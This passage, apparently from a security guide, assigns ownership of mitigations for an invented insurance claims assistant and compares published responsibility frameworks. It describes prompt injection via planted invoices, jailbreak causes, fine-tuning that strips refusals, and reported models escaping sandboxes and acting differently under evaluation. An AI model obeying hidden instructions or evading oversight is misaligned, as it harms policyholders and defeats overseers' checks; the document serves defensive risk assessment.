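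Suppose the cloud company shares its store of processed prompts between customers, which leaves the assistant open to the timing attack. The software firm asks for a separate store, but the cloud company refuses because sharing saves computing power. OWASP advises customers to ask an outside party how it deals with a risk. If the answer remains unclear, it advises them to choose between accepting the risk, adding their own mitigations, and avoiding the risk by not using that party. The software firm has the same choices after a clear refusal.

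The software firm could add a compensating control by putting a secret random string at the start of every prompt the assistant sends. The store matches prompts from the beginning, so a stranger who doesn't know the string can't produce a match. The insurer's own prompts all begin with the string, so they still benefit from the store. This adds little overhead, but the protection ends if the string leaks, and response times may reveal other things.

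Some owners are willing but unable to implement their mitigations. No model developer can promise that its model will ignore every hidden instruction, and a small software firm may not know how to contain an agent safely. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* recommends that researchers supply ready-made tools for such firms, including prebuilt sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep an agent's code away from other systems. Until a firm has such a tool, the register should record the mitigation as missing, not planned.

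If no compensating control is good enough, a named person can accept the residual risk. Kressel and colleagues say an organisation must accept, transfer, ignore or otherwise manage residual risk, for example through insurance. Assessors should remove "ignore" from these options, because an ignored risk has no owner. Insurance can pay for the consequences of a leak, but a stranger will still have the policyholder's medical letter. The person who accepts a risk also needs the authority to stop the system, because a project manager who can't switch the assistant off isn't in a position to decide that it should keep running.

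The remaining choice is not to deploy the system, or to leave out part of it. Without its email tool, the claims assistant could not send a policyholder's file to anyone, and handlers would write their own emails. In a similar example from OWASP, an organisation that worries only about leaks of sensitive data doesn't have to treat indirect prompt injection as a risk if the system has no way to send data to an attacker. Removing the claims assistant's email tool would still leave the threat to payments.

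### An ownership register for the claims assistant

The assistant and the register below are invented. The head of claims has accepted every entry in the last column. A real register would give her name, the date she accepted them and the next review date.

| Threat | Mitigation | Layer | Owner | Accountable party | Verifier | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction steers the model | Training against prompt injection | Model | Model developer | Model developer | Software firm | Planted invoices tried on each new version | New wording works |
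| Hidden instruction reaches the model | Filter on incoming documents | Application | Software firm | Software firm | Testing company | Share of planted documents missed | Attacker rewrites the text until it passes |
| Assistant emails a file to a stranger | Email only to addresses on the claim file | Application | Software firm | Insurer | Testing company | Log of where test emails went | The claimant is on the file |
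| Assistant opens unrelated records | Account opens only records of customers on the claim | Enterprise | Insurer (database team) | Insurer | Insurer's auditors | Test lookups that the database refused | In a collision, the other driver's record is open |
| Assistant changes bank details | Account can only read | Enterprise | Insurer (database team) | Insurer | Insurer's auditors | Test change that the database refused | A later project widens the account's rights |
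| False invoice leads to overpayment | Handler checks the original invoice before approving | Enterprise | Insurer (claims department) | Insurer | Insurer's auditors | Second check of 50 payments a month | Handlers approve without reading |
| Handler jailbreaks the assistant | Log of prompts under each handler's name | Application | Software firm | Insurer | Insurer's auditors | Test prompt found in the log | Insurer finds out afterwards |
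| Another cloud customer guesses a prompt | Secret string at the start of each prompt | Application | Software firm | Software firm | Testing company | Timing test from a second account | String leaks |
| Cloud company keeps medical letters | Deletion of prompts from no-retention accounts | Platform | Cloud company | Cloud company | Outside auditor | Auditor's report | A court orders the company to keep its logs |
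| Cloud company keeps medical letters | Account stays in no-retention mode | Platform | Software firm | Software firm | Insurer (security team) | Monthly copy of the setting | Someone changes it between checks |
| Service runs a different model | Weekly comparison of answers to fixed prompts | Application | Software firm | Software firm | Insurer (security team) | Results set against earlier weeks | Small changes go unnoticed |
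| PDF package contains malicious code | Fixed version, tested before each update | Application | Software firm | Software firm | Testing company | List of components and versions | Flaw that nobody has found |
| Thief uses a handler's password | Second check at login for all staff | Enterprise | Insurer (IT department) | Insurer | Insurer's auditors | List of accounts without it | Thief takes over an open session |

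The software firm owns seven of the 13 mitigations and the insurer owns four. The insurer is accountable for six, including the email rule and the prompt log, which only the software firm can change. For those two, the insurer needs a contract that lets it require the software firm to change the code by a deadline.

A mitigation's layer doesn't always determine its owner. The no-retention mode is a setting on the cloud company's platform, but the software firm controls it. An assessor who assigned owners by layer would have credited the cloud company with both parts of that control.

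The entry on the model's training is weaker than it looks, because the model developer has no contract with the insurer. The developer is accountable only in the sense that nobody else could be accountable for the training.

The entry on court orders reflects a real case noted by OWASP, in which a court required OpenAI to retain logs for a period because of litigation. A similar order could require the cloud company to keep the letters even if it did everything it promised.

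The weekly comparison of answers is the best the software firm can do with a closed model. Zhou and colleagues explain that a statistical test can check a service against a model's published weights, but if the weights are secret, the test can only compare the service with its own earlier answers. If the service ran the wrong model from the first day, the comparison would not detect the error.

### Buying finished software or hosting the model

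The threats would be much the same, but some mitigations would have different owners, if the insurer bought the assistant as finished software or had the software firm build it on open weights (model weights that anyone can download) running on the insurer's own servers.

| Mitigation | Custom application, hosted model | Finished software | Open weights on the insurer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
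| Training against prompt injection | Model developer owns it and answers for it | Model developer owns it, and the vendor answers for choosing that model | Software firm can retrain the model, and the insurer answers for the result |
| Email only to addresses on the claim file | Software firm owns it, and the insurer answers for it | Vendor owns the rule and answers for it, and the insurer answers for switching it on | No change |
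| Deletion of prompts | Cloud company owns it and answers for it | Vendor answers for it, and its cloud supplier does the deleting | Insurer owns it and answers for it, and its auditors can inspect the disks |

When the insurer buys finished software, it deals with fewer companies and can change less. It can't swap the model, and it may not know which one the vendor uses. The email rule becomes a hybrid control, because the vendor writes the rule and the insurer's administrator decides whether it applies. If the vendor offers no such rule, the insurer has to buy a different product or leave the email function off.

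With open weights, the insurer replaces the cloud company as the model's provider. It can then, at least in principle, implement many of the 30 defences that need the provider's cooperation, while those that protect customers from the provider no longer serve a purpose. But the insurer also takes on the provider's threats, so the register needs a new entry for someone breaking into the insurer's servers and altering the model. The original developer can do little to help because, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* points out, it can neither recall nor monitor weights it has released. If it finds a weakness, it can publish a new version, but the insurer has to install it.

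OWASP rates a model on the customer's own premises as the most secure option, but the largest models are not available this way. It also advises customers to compare fairly, since a vendor may protect its servers better than they could protect their own. An insurer with two system administrators should probably take that advice seriously. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so an insurer that has the model retrained should ask its lawyers whether retraining counts as a substantial modification.

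### One accountable party and joint failures

Making exactly one party accountable for each part encourages parties to focus on their own entries in the register, so they may overlook failures that don't belong to any single entry.

The register above contains a failure that neither owner's rule prevents. The database team lets the assistant's account open the other driver's record in a collision claim because the assistant can email only people on the claim file. The software firm lets the assistant email anyone on the claim file because the account can open only records connected with the claim. Both rules pass their tests, but a claimant can hide an instruction in his invoice that makes the assistant email him the other driver's record. The last column lists each half of this failure as a tolerable residual risk, and neither the database team nor the software firm has violated its own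 entry.

Research on AI systems offers some support for this objection. Zhou and colleagues describe work on training-data privacy by Debenedetti and colleagues, which found that components around a model, such as training-data deduplication and output filters, can leak information and invalidate a privacy guarantee that holds for the model alone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that any claim of assurance should state which layers it covers. None of the studies they collected tests how defences at different layers work together, so these studies don't show how common such failures are in practice.

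Alternatively, the software firm and the insurer could be jointly accountable for any record that reached the wrong person, and neither could escape by showing that its own part had worked. This is a reasonable way to share the cost, but a worse way to organise the work, because if the rule needs changing on a Friday evening, it isn't clear whom to call.

It is better to keep one accountable party for each part and add one person who owns the risk of the whole system. US federal agencies have such a post, called the authorizing official. The chapter *security control designations*, from a superseded edition of NIST's control catalogue, assigns responsibility for system-specific controls to system owners and authorizing officials.

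For the claims assistant, the head of claims can do this job. The register gets an extra entry for each attack path, with her as the accountable party and the testing company as verifier. The evidence is a test of the whole path using planted invoices. She reads down the last column, looking for residual risks that add up to an attack. Once she sees that the claimant is on the file and the other driver's record is open, she can ask the database team for the stricter permission, which covers only the customer whose claim is on the screen.

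She can't see inside the cloud company or the model, so her view of the whole system is only as good as the evidence in the register. She also has no authority over the model developer. The other parties may treat her as the person to blame and stop worrying about how their parts fit together. Her power to suspend the assistant partly guards against this, because it gives the software firm a reason to answer her questions. That power is also a reason to choose the owner of the overall risk from the deploying organisation, the only party that can stop its staff from using the system.

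## How published frameworks divide responsibility

Several companies and industry bodies have published schemes that divide the security duties for an AI system among the parties involved, and an assessor can start from these. The schemes recognise different parties and use "responsible" to mean different things, so an assessor who copies a line from one into an ownership register can easily name the wrong owner for a mitigation.

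### The parties each scheme recognises

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the training data, the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model. The application layer is the service that people use, along with the documents, tools and other data connected to it. The usage layer covers what the customer's staff do with that service, including their accounts, devices and data, and the rules and training they receive.

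Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for its security. As in the cloud model, who that is depends on the type of service. For the claims assistant, the customer is responsible for the application, and in practice the customer is the software firm.

Microsoft also notes that a provider may run a control and offer it to the customer as a setting. A prompt filter whose strictness each customer chooses would be one such hybrid control and would have two entries in the register.

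Google's *Controls*, a list in its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), divides responsibility by individual control rather than by layer. It marks whether model creators, model consumers or both can implement each of its 24 controls. Creators alone can implement three, all of which concern the data used to train and evaluate models. Consumers alone can implement six, including limits on who may use an application and on what an agent may do. Both can implement the other 15, although four of these apply to consumers only if they store models themselves.

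Google marks who *can* implement each control, which comes close to naming an owner, so an assessor can use the list as a quick check. For example, if a register lists removing poisoned training data as the insurer's work, the assessor can catch the mistake by checking Google's list. The list is less useful for the 15 shared controls because it doesn't divide the work between the two sides.

Google also links its controls to risks. It links three specifically to prompt injection: filtering what goes into the model, checking what comes out, and training and testing the model against hostile input. It links the control on agent permissions to other risks, such as "rogue actions", so an assessor who looked up only prompt injection would miss measures such as the read-only database account.

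The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix provides separate guidance for each role. For example, it advises application providers to have an independent assessment every year. This suits a company that knows its role and wants to know what to do, but an assessor comparing several companies must read the guidance for their different roles side by side.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) builds on earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's, and has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The additions cover industry regulation, data owners, and the companies that train models. CoSAI's claim that the older models do not address the governance of training data is a little unfair to Microsoft, which counts training data among the things a platform operator must safeguard. Separating the company that trains a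 model from the company that runs it is still an improvement, and in the claims assistant they are different companies.

CoSAI defines eight roles. Five are suppliers: the providers of models, data, platforms, and software for building agents, and the company that serves the model to its users. The other three are the application developer, the people who use the system, and those who govern it, such as risk officers and compliance teams.

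The next table places the parties to the claims assistant in three of the schemes.

| Party | Microsoft | Google | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Platform layer | Model creator | Model provider |
| Cloud company | Platform layer | No clear place, but closest to a consumer that stores models | Platform provider and model serving |
| Software firm | Application layer | Model consumer | Application developer |
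| Insurer | Usage layer | Model consumer | AI system governance, with the claims handlers as users |
| Supplier of the PDF package | No place | No place | No obvious place |

Each of the simpler schemes merges two parties that the register has to list separately. Under Microsoft's layers, the model developer and the cloud company look like one provider, so an assessor might ask the cloud company to retrain a model it only hosts. Google's two roles merge the software firm and the insurer, which have a contract with each other and could end up in court over who should have done what. The supplier of the PDF package has no obvious place in any of the three frameworks.

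### Five controls compared

The schemes diverge most visibly on particular controls. In the table below, "silent" means that the scheme does not assign the control to anyone.

| Control | Microsoft | Google | CoSAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filtering | Whoever runs the platform filters, and whoever runs the application adds a safety system | Creators and consumers | Model provider accountable for content filtering, application developer for the application's safety systems | Agreement that several parties filter, conflict over who answers for the filter beneath the application |
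| Access rights | Usage layer, so the customer | Consumers, for applications and agents | Deploying organisation accountable, platform provider responsible | Agreement |
| Data classification | Silent, though the usage layer includes "data protection and governance" | Silent | Deploying organisation accountable, but also among the data provider's duties | Silence in two schemes, overlap in the third |
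| Model testing | Silent on who tests | Creators and consumers | Model provider tests the model, with separate tests for the platform and application | Agreement between two schemes, silence in one |
| Logging | Silent on prompts, with monitoring of devices in the usage layer | Consumers, for an agent's actions | Model provider accountable for "auditability" | Conflict |

The omission of data classification is the easiest to overlook. Classifying data means sorting it by sensitivity so that other rules can treat each class differently. If nobody has marked medical letters as more sensitive than repair invoices, the software firm has no basis for keeping the medical letters out of an email. Only the insurer can decide how sensitive its customers' letters are. An assessor who worked from Google's list alone could assign an owner to every entry in the register and still leave out data classification.

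Google's answer on logging fits the claims assistant better. The model developer doesn't host the model and never sees a claims handler's prompt, so it can't keep a record of who asked for what. The software firm can, because every prompt passes through its application. CoSAI may mean something narrower by "auditability", such as documents about how the developer built the model, but it doesn't define the term. Elsewhere, it expects platform providers to let customers control how long logs are kept, and the people who govern the system to decide whether a log of an agent's session counts as a record they must keep.

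The conflict over filtering matters less than it seems, because a register would list a filter on the cloud company's servers, training inside the model and a filter in the application as three separate mitigations. The assessor only has to avoid combining them into one "prompt filtering" entry and using a single scheme to decide who owns it.

Two of the schemes assign testing to both the creators and the users of a model, but the two groups' tests measure different things. The model developer can measure how often its model obeys hidden instructions in general, while the insurer needs to know how often the claims assistant does so when it reads repair invoices. CoSAI partly reflects this difference by making customers of a hosted platform responsible for evaluating models before they choose one.

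### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI illustrates its layers with an example in which an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a customer-facing chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot reveals personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds four parties accountable, each for a different failure. The last column of the table adds whether each measure could have stopped the leak, which CoSAI does not consider.

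| Party | Accountable for | Could it have stopped the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The base model's susceptibility to injection, and documenting its known weaknesses | Sometimes, because training makes success less likely |
| Cloud or platform provider | Protections in the infrastructure, such as isolation between customers | No |
| Application developer | Guardrails, checks on input, and controls on the data the chatbot can reach | Yes, if software enforces the limit on data |
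| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and procedures for incidents | Yes, if it had ruled out access to that data |

The cloud provider's isolation could not have prevented this leak because the chatbot and its database belong to the same customer. Isolation keeps the damage from spreading to the provider's other customers, and CoSAI presents it as a way to contain harm. It belongs in an assessment, but counting it as a defence against this leak would overstate the system's protection.

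The application developer answers for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data, and the deploying organisation answers for deciding which data the chatbot could use. This separates a decision from its enforcement, which works well if the parties know who is responsible for each. For the claims assistant, the head of claims might decide that the assistant may open only the claimant's own record. An assessor who followed the example literally would make the software firm accountable for enforcing that decision. But the insurer's database team sets the permissions of the assistant's account, so the firm would be accountable for a setting it can't change. CoSAI allows for this by accepting that the role responsible for an activity may vary between systems. The assessor should find out who can change the account's permissions before copying a role from the example.

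CoSAI expects this division to end a familiar cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limits. The division might do so if the four parties had agreed to it beforehand, but the developer of the model behind the claims assistant has no contract with the insurer. The example also includes no one who is responsible for the leak as a whole, the way the head of claims is responsible for the claims assistant.

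### The rule of one accountable party

CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its role tables follow this rule, marking one party "Accountable" in each of their 17 rows, which range from user training to computing infrastructure.

The tables are less reliable on who does the work. CoSAI describes them as RACI assignments, in which the responsible party usually does the work and the accountable party answers for it. In the four rows on the application, which cover its design, data connections, safety systems and integration security, the application developer is accountable and the deploying organisation is responsible. Under the usual definitions, the insurer would write the claims assistant's code and the software firm would answer for it. CoSAI probably uses "responsible" loosely, for a party with some lesser duty. An assessor who recorded the "responsible"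 party as the owner would assign the insurer measures that only the software firm can change.

The main tables also reduce the eight roles to five columns. Users and those who govern the system share a column, although a user such as a claims handler can't be accountable for the insurer's training programme. The data provider has no column, so the tables don't show what it must do.

A separate table divides duties by type of service and doesn't follow the rule. For each of the five layers, it lists the customer's part and the provider's part under four types of service: finished software, a hosted platform, a hosted platform for agents, and rented infrastructure. All 20 of the provider's cells read "Provider-managed", which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating the layer and the customer inheriting its controls. But seven of the customer's cells read "Customer-owned", which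 the legend defines as the customer being fully accountable, with no default controls from the provider.

If the insurer rented bare machines and ran its own model and application on them, the row for the application layer would make the insurer fully accountable. The same row would have the company renting out the machines own and operate that application, which contradicts the insurer's entry. Another 11 of the customer's cells are marked "Shared", which is also hard to reconcile with a provider that runs everything.

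The cells may contain a drafting error, or "Provider-managed" may mean only that the provider manages whatever it supplies. CoSAI also describes these duties in an appendix, which resolves most of the conflict. With rented infrastructure, the provider supplies computing power, storage and networking, while the customer manages the operating system, the software that serves the model, the guardrails and the monitoring. With a hosted platform, which the claims assistant uses, the provider supplies a choice of models, the computing infrastructure and basic guardrails, while the customer designs the application and its safety systems. The appendix is a better guide for an assessor than the summary table.

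CoSAI's summary of the evidence to collect may also conflict with the rule, because it names two accountable parties for each of the information, application and platform layers. A layer contains several components, so each party could be accountable for different ones, but the summary doesn't show which. CoSAI does break the rule for agents with the most autonomy, where the provider of the agent platform shares accountability with the application developer.

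### What 272 experts thought about security vulnerabilities

The frameworks reflect what their publishers think each party should do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* offers a wider range of opinion because it surveyed experts in 37 countries on who should address each of 24 risks, including "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks".

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and may revise their answers. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Apart from a general question about their greatest concerns, the experts rated only risks they knew about, and 103 claimed expertise in security vulnerabilities. They scored seven kinds of party on a scale from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible".

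The median score for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and the experts reached consensus on this for most risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 on most risks. People affected by AI without using it themselves typically scored 2 or 3. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and a large share to fall exactly on it. The study gives that share as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.

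One panellist disagreed with what they described as the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. The panellist argued that the vulnerability lies in the AI system, not the model, so whoever deploys the system has to manage its security. They added that no system is expected to secure itself, and that it is already hard to hold ordinary software vendors responsible for flaws in their products.

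The point about the system is the strongest part of this argument, as the insurer's over-permissive database account illustrates. The other two points are weaker. Software makers routinely build protections into their own products, and the difficulty of holding vendors responsible doesn't settle whether they should be. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already places security obligations on vendors.

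Another panellist traced prompt injection to the design of the models and concluded that only safeguards outside the model can reduce it, although those safeguards also make mistakes. The comment supports both sides, because the weakness starts with the model developer but others control most of the available measures.

A third expert, rating the related risk of cyberattacks that use AI, assigned responsibility according to who controls the systems under attack and can repair them. The expert ranked deployers first because they run the networks, manage the access keys and respond to incidents. Model developers and infrastructure providers came next, with high responsibility for secure components and for isolation between customers. This is the most useful of the three answers for an ownership register because it starts from who can change what and still gives model developers some responsibility.

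Some of the disagreement comes from the study's definition of "deployer", which covers anyone who puts AI into products or services, whether for its own staff or for customers. As the dissenting expert pointed out, this includes a model developer that sells access to its model. The two sides agree on who should fix a vulnerability in the developer's own hosted service.

The scores also combine three aspects of responsibility. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these were a party's obligation to lead on a risk, its capability to address it and its part in causing it. A 5 for model developers could reflect any of these. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask separately who could act and who should. An assessor has to ask both questions to tell the owner from the accountable party. The experts could also give several parties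 a 5 for the same risk, so their scores don't identify a single accountable party, which CoSAI's rule requires.

The panel was broad but uneven. Of the experts who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. A bank that uses other companies' models has some interest in a finding that the developers are responsible, although the researchers report that the bank had no influence on the data or analysis. They also say that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values and that more data would not resolve it. The study is good evidence of what specialists expect from model developers, but weak evidence about who can carry out a particular mitigation.

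### Guidance without evidence of fewer incidents

None of these schemes is binding, so the insurer can't enforce a responsibility table against a cloud company that never signed it, even if that company fails to isolate its customers. Microsoft's scheme is documentation for its customers, and Google describes its list as controls "available to organizations". CoSAI labels its framework a non-standards document and leaves the consequences of failure to laws, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to write remedies into their agreements with suppliers.

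The publishers also have interests. The CoSAI reviewers listed with a company address work for Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Dell and Cisco, and none works for an insurer, a bank or a hospital. Even so, CoSAI's tables don't seem to favour suppliers, since they make the model provider accountable for content filtering as well as the model's safety. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished software such as its Copilot products, then consider hosted platforms, and build their own models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells those products, but its reasoning is sound for a company with few security staff.

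According to MIT's summary of the expert study, voluntary action by developers is not enough, and AI needs rules and systems to enforce them. The same doubt applies to voluntary schemes for dividing responsibility, because a company can adopt one and fill in its tables without changing any permissions.

CoSAI claims that its framework ends finger-pointing during incidents, reduces blind spots, speeds up vendors' responses and simplifies procurement. It gives no measurements of these benefits, and the framework was only four months old in October 2026, so its users have had little time to collect any. Google's list and Microsoft's guidance contain no incident figures either. The expert study doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the researchers didn't ask which mitigations work.

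In the first phase of CoSAI's plan for adopting the framework, an organisation succeeds if it has mapped all its AI systems to the five layers, sorted its vendors by role and documented the gaps in responsibility. These measures concern paperwork, so an insurer could meet all three while its assistant's database account still had permission to delete records.

To show that a scheme reduces incidents, researchers would have to compare organisations that use it with similar ones that don't. The results would be hard to interpret, because a company that assigns an owner to every control is probably more careful in other ways too. Incidents also go unreported, and a company with better logs may discover more of them and appear less secure.

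A single organisation can run a more modest test. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and tests of coordination with vendors. The insurer could stage the invoice attack this way and time how long the team takes to reach someone who can switch off the email tool. It could do this first without the ownership register, then some weeks later with the register and a different attack. Two exercises wouldn't prove much, and reaching the software firm faster wouldn't necessarily prevent a leak, but the insurer would learn whether the people named in its register answer when called.

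## Protections built into the model

In the claims assistant's register, the model developer owns one entry, training against prompt injection. The developer also does several other jobs that protect the insurer and that the insurer can't do itself. The insurer and its software firm can choose the model, decide when to change it, and control any data used to retrain it.

### What only the model developer can do

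After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and on people's ratings of its answers. The model learns a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden requests, and jailbreaks exploit the gaps in that tendency.

Wei and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, traced jailbreaks to two causes. The first is a conflict of goals, because the developer trains the model both to do what users ask and to refuse some requests. A handler can exploit this conflict by requesting a false medical report as a scene from a novel. The second is uneven coverage. A model learns its abilities from far more text than its safety training includes, so it may be able to process a harmful request in an unusual format without having seen examples of refusals in that format. Only the developer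 can add those examples to its safety training.

The instruction hierarchy also comes from training. A training example for the invoice attack would contain the application's instructions, a handler's request for a summary and an invoice with a planted command. The developer would reward the answer that summarises the invoice and ignores the command.

Two academic methods from 2024 show how a developer can train a model to separate instructions from data. In StruQ, from the University of California, Berkeley, software puts the instruction and the data in separate fields with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copy of the markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers train the model on examples whose data contains a planted command and whose correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, by an overlapping group that included researchers at Meta, trains the model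 on pairs of answers to the same input, making the answer that follows the real instruction more likely and the one that follows the planted command less likely. Both methods change the model's weights, so the software firm could not add either to a closed model that it reaches through an interface.

The developer must also protect the weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without any account or filter and train the refusals away. Customers have little evidence of how well developers do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 AI companies' policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, which include measures against model theft. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These scores cover much more than weight security, and they measure written commitments. The insurer sees only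 a company's description of its work, which could be poor even if the company guards its weights well.

Weights can also leak through the interface. Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of commercial OpenAI models for less than $20, using the token probabilities that the interface returned with its answers, according to Zhou and colleagues. Providers later restricted that feature.

The last job is closing abusive accounts, which requires a view across many customers. One study in Zhou and colleagues' review found 212 malicious services for sale on underground markets. Closing accounts can stop the services that ran on public model interfaces with jailbreak prompts, but not those that ran on uncensored models, which need no account. Developers can also limit who gets access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered as two products.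 Organisations must apply for Mythos, which has weaker restrictions on cybersecurity and biology.

In the claims assistant, the cloud company runs the interface, so it may be the one that closes accounts. All the handlers share the software firm's account, so the insurer could lose the whole assistant if one handler abuses it. The log of prompts under each handler's name lets the software firm find and lock out that handler before the cloud company closes the account.

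### Injection and jailbreak figures in the 2026 system cards

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison of models from three developers. The comparison comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. It uses an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, and gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts.

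| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attack attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured rate was 2.0%, which suggests that the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios while others hold up under repeated attempts.

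Anthropic published these figures, including those for its competitors, and its own models perform best. Using an outside firm's benchmark reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it, because the firm, Gray Swan, has worked with several of the companies it tests. For example, the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on a large public injection competition has authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes.

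The developers have since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", though less severe ones may exist.

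The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's newer card, which says the company adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but a customer can't use the statement to calculate a jailbreak rate for its own application.

### Why a model's figure doesn't carry over to the claims assistant

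The same model can give very different results in different settings. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February card. In its later article on Opus 4.8, the attacks came from a Gray Swan tool that adapts to the model.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, constrained coding environment | 200 | 0% | No figure |
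| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen | 1 | 17.8% | No figure |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding environment | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

A software firm that read only the first row would wrongly conclude that injection was solved. The first and last rows also suggest that the newer model does worse on coding tasks, but the comparison is inconclusive because the attacks may have differed.

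Opus 5 did far better in a browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The tests also didn't cover the claims assistant, which reads PDFs and uses prompts and tools written by the software firm.

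The added safeguards are mostly separate programs around the model, such as the filters covered in the next section, and the customer may not get them all. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the interface without them. The software firm uses the interface, so it has to write such instructions itself.

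Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The tested version also sometimes differs from the released one. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the research organisation METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

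At most, a figure from a card can replace the attack path's invented 5% chance that the model follows the hidden instruction. The other steps still depend on the filter and the database permissions.

### Choosing a model, fixing its version and retesting it

Customers influence these protections most through their choice of model. In Gray Swan's test, the attack succeeded about ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Price is an uncertain guide because cheaper models improve too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a gain in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work. A cheap model that reads thousands of invoices needs to resist hidden commands as much as an expensive one does.

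The application developer usually also chooses the model version. Many services accept either a general name, which points to the provider's current default version, or the name of a fixed version. Using the fixed name, called version pinning, prevents the provider from switching the application to a new model, but the provider can still change the filters and servers around the model and will eventually retire the version. A pinned model also misses later improvements in training.

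New model versions can behave very differently from old ones. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but an agent that depended on the old version's habits would also behave differently after the upgrade.

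Opus 5.5 also did worse than Opus 5 on some measures. It gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often, and in longer conversations it got better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise describes mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on standard safety tests.

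Because of changes like these, the register has the software firm test each new version with planted invoices. The firm should also keep the old version available in case the new one does worse. Small tests give only weak evidence of which version is more vulnerable. Suppose the old version follows the hidden instruction in 2 of 200 invoices and the new one in 6 of 200. If the two versions were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a quarter of the time. With 2,000 invoices for each version, counts of 20 and 60 would leave little doubt that the new version is more vulnerable.

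### Fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The insurer might want to fine-tune the assistant's model on old claims so that its summaries match the house style. The provider runs the training, but the customer supplies the data, and the result is a new model that the developer's system card does not describe.

Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with a handful of harmful examples, at trivial cost. Training on harmless data also weakened the model's safety, which matters more to an insurer acting in good faith. Current models may hold up better, since GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. Providers check customers' uploaded data, but researchers have shown that disguised harmful examples can pass those checks.

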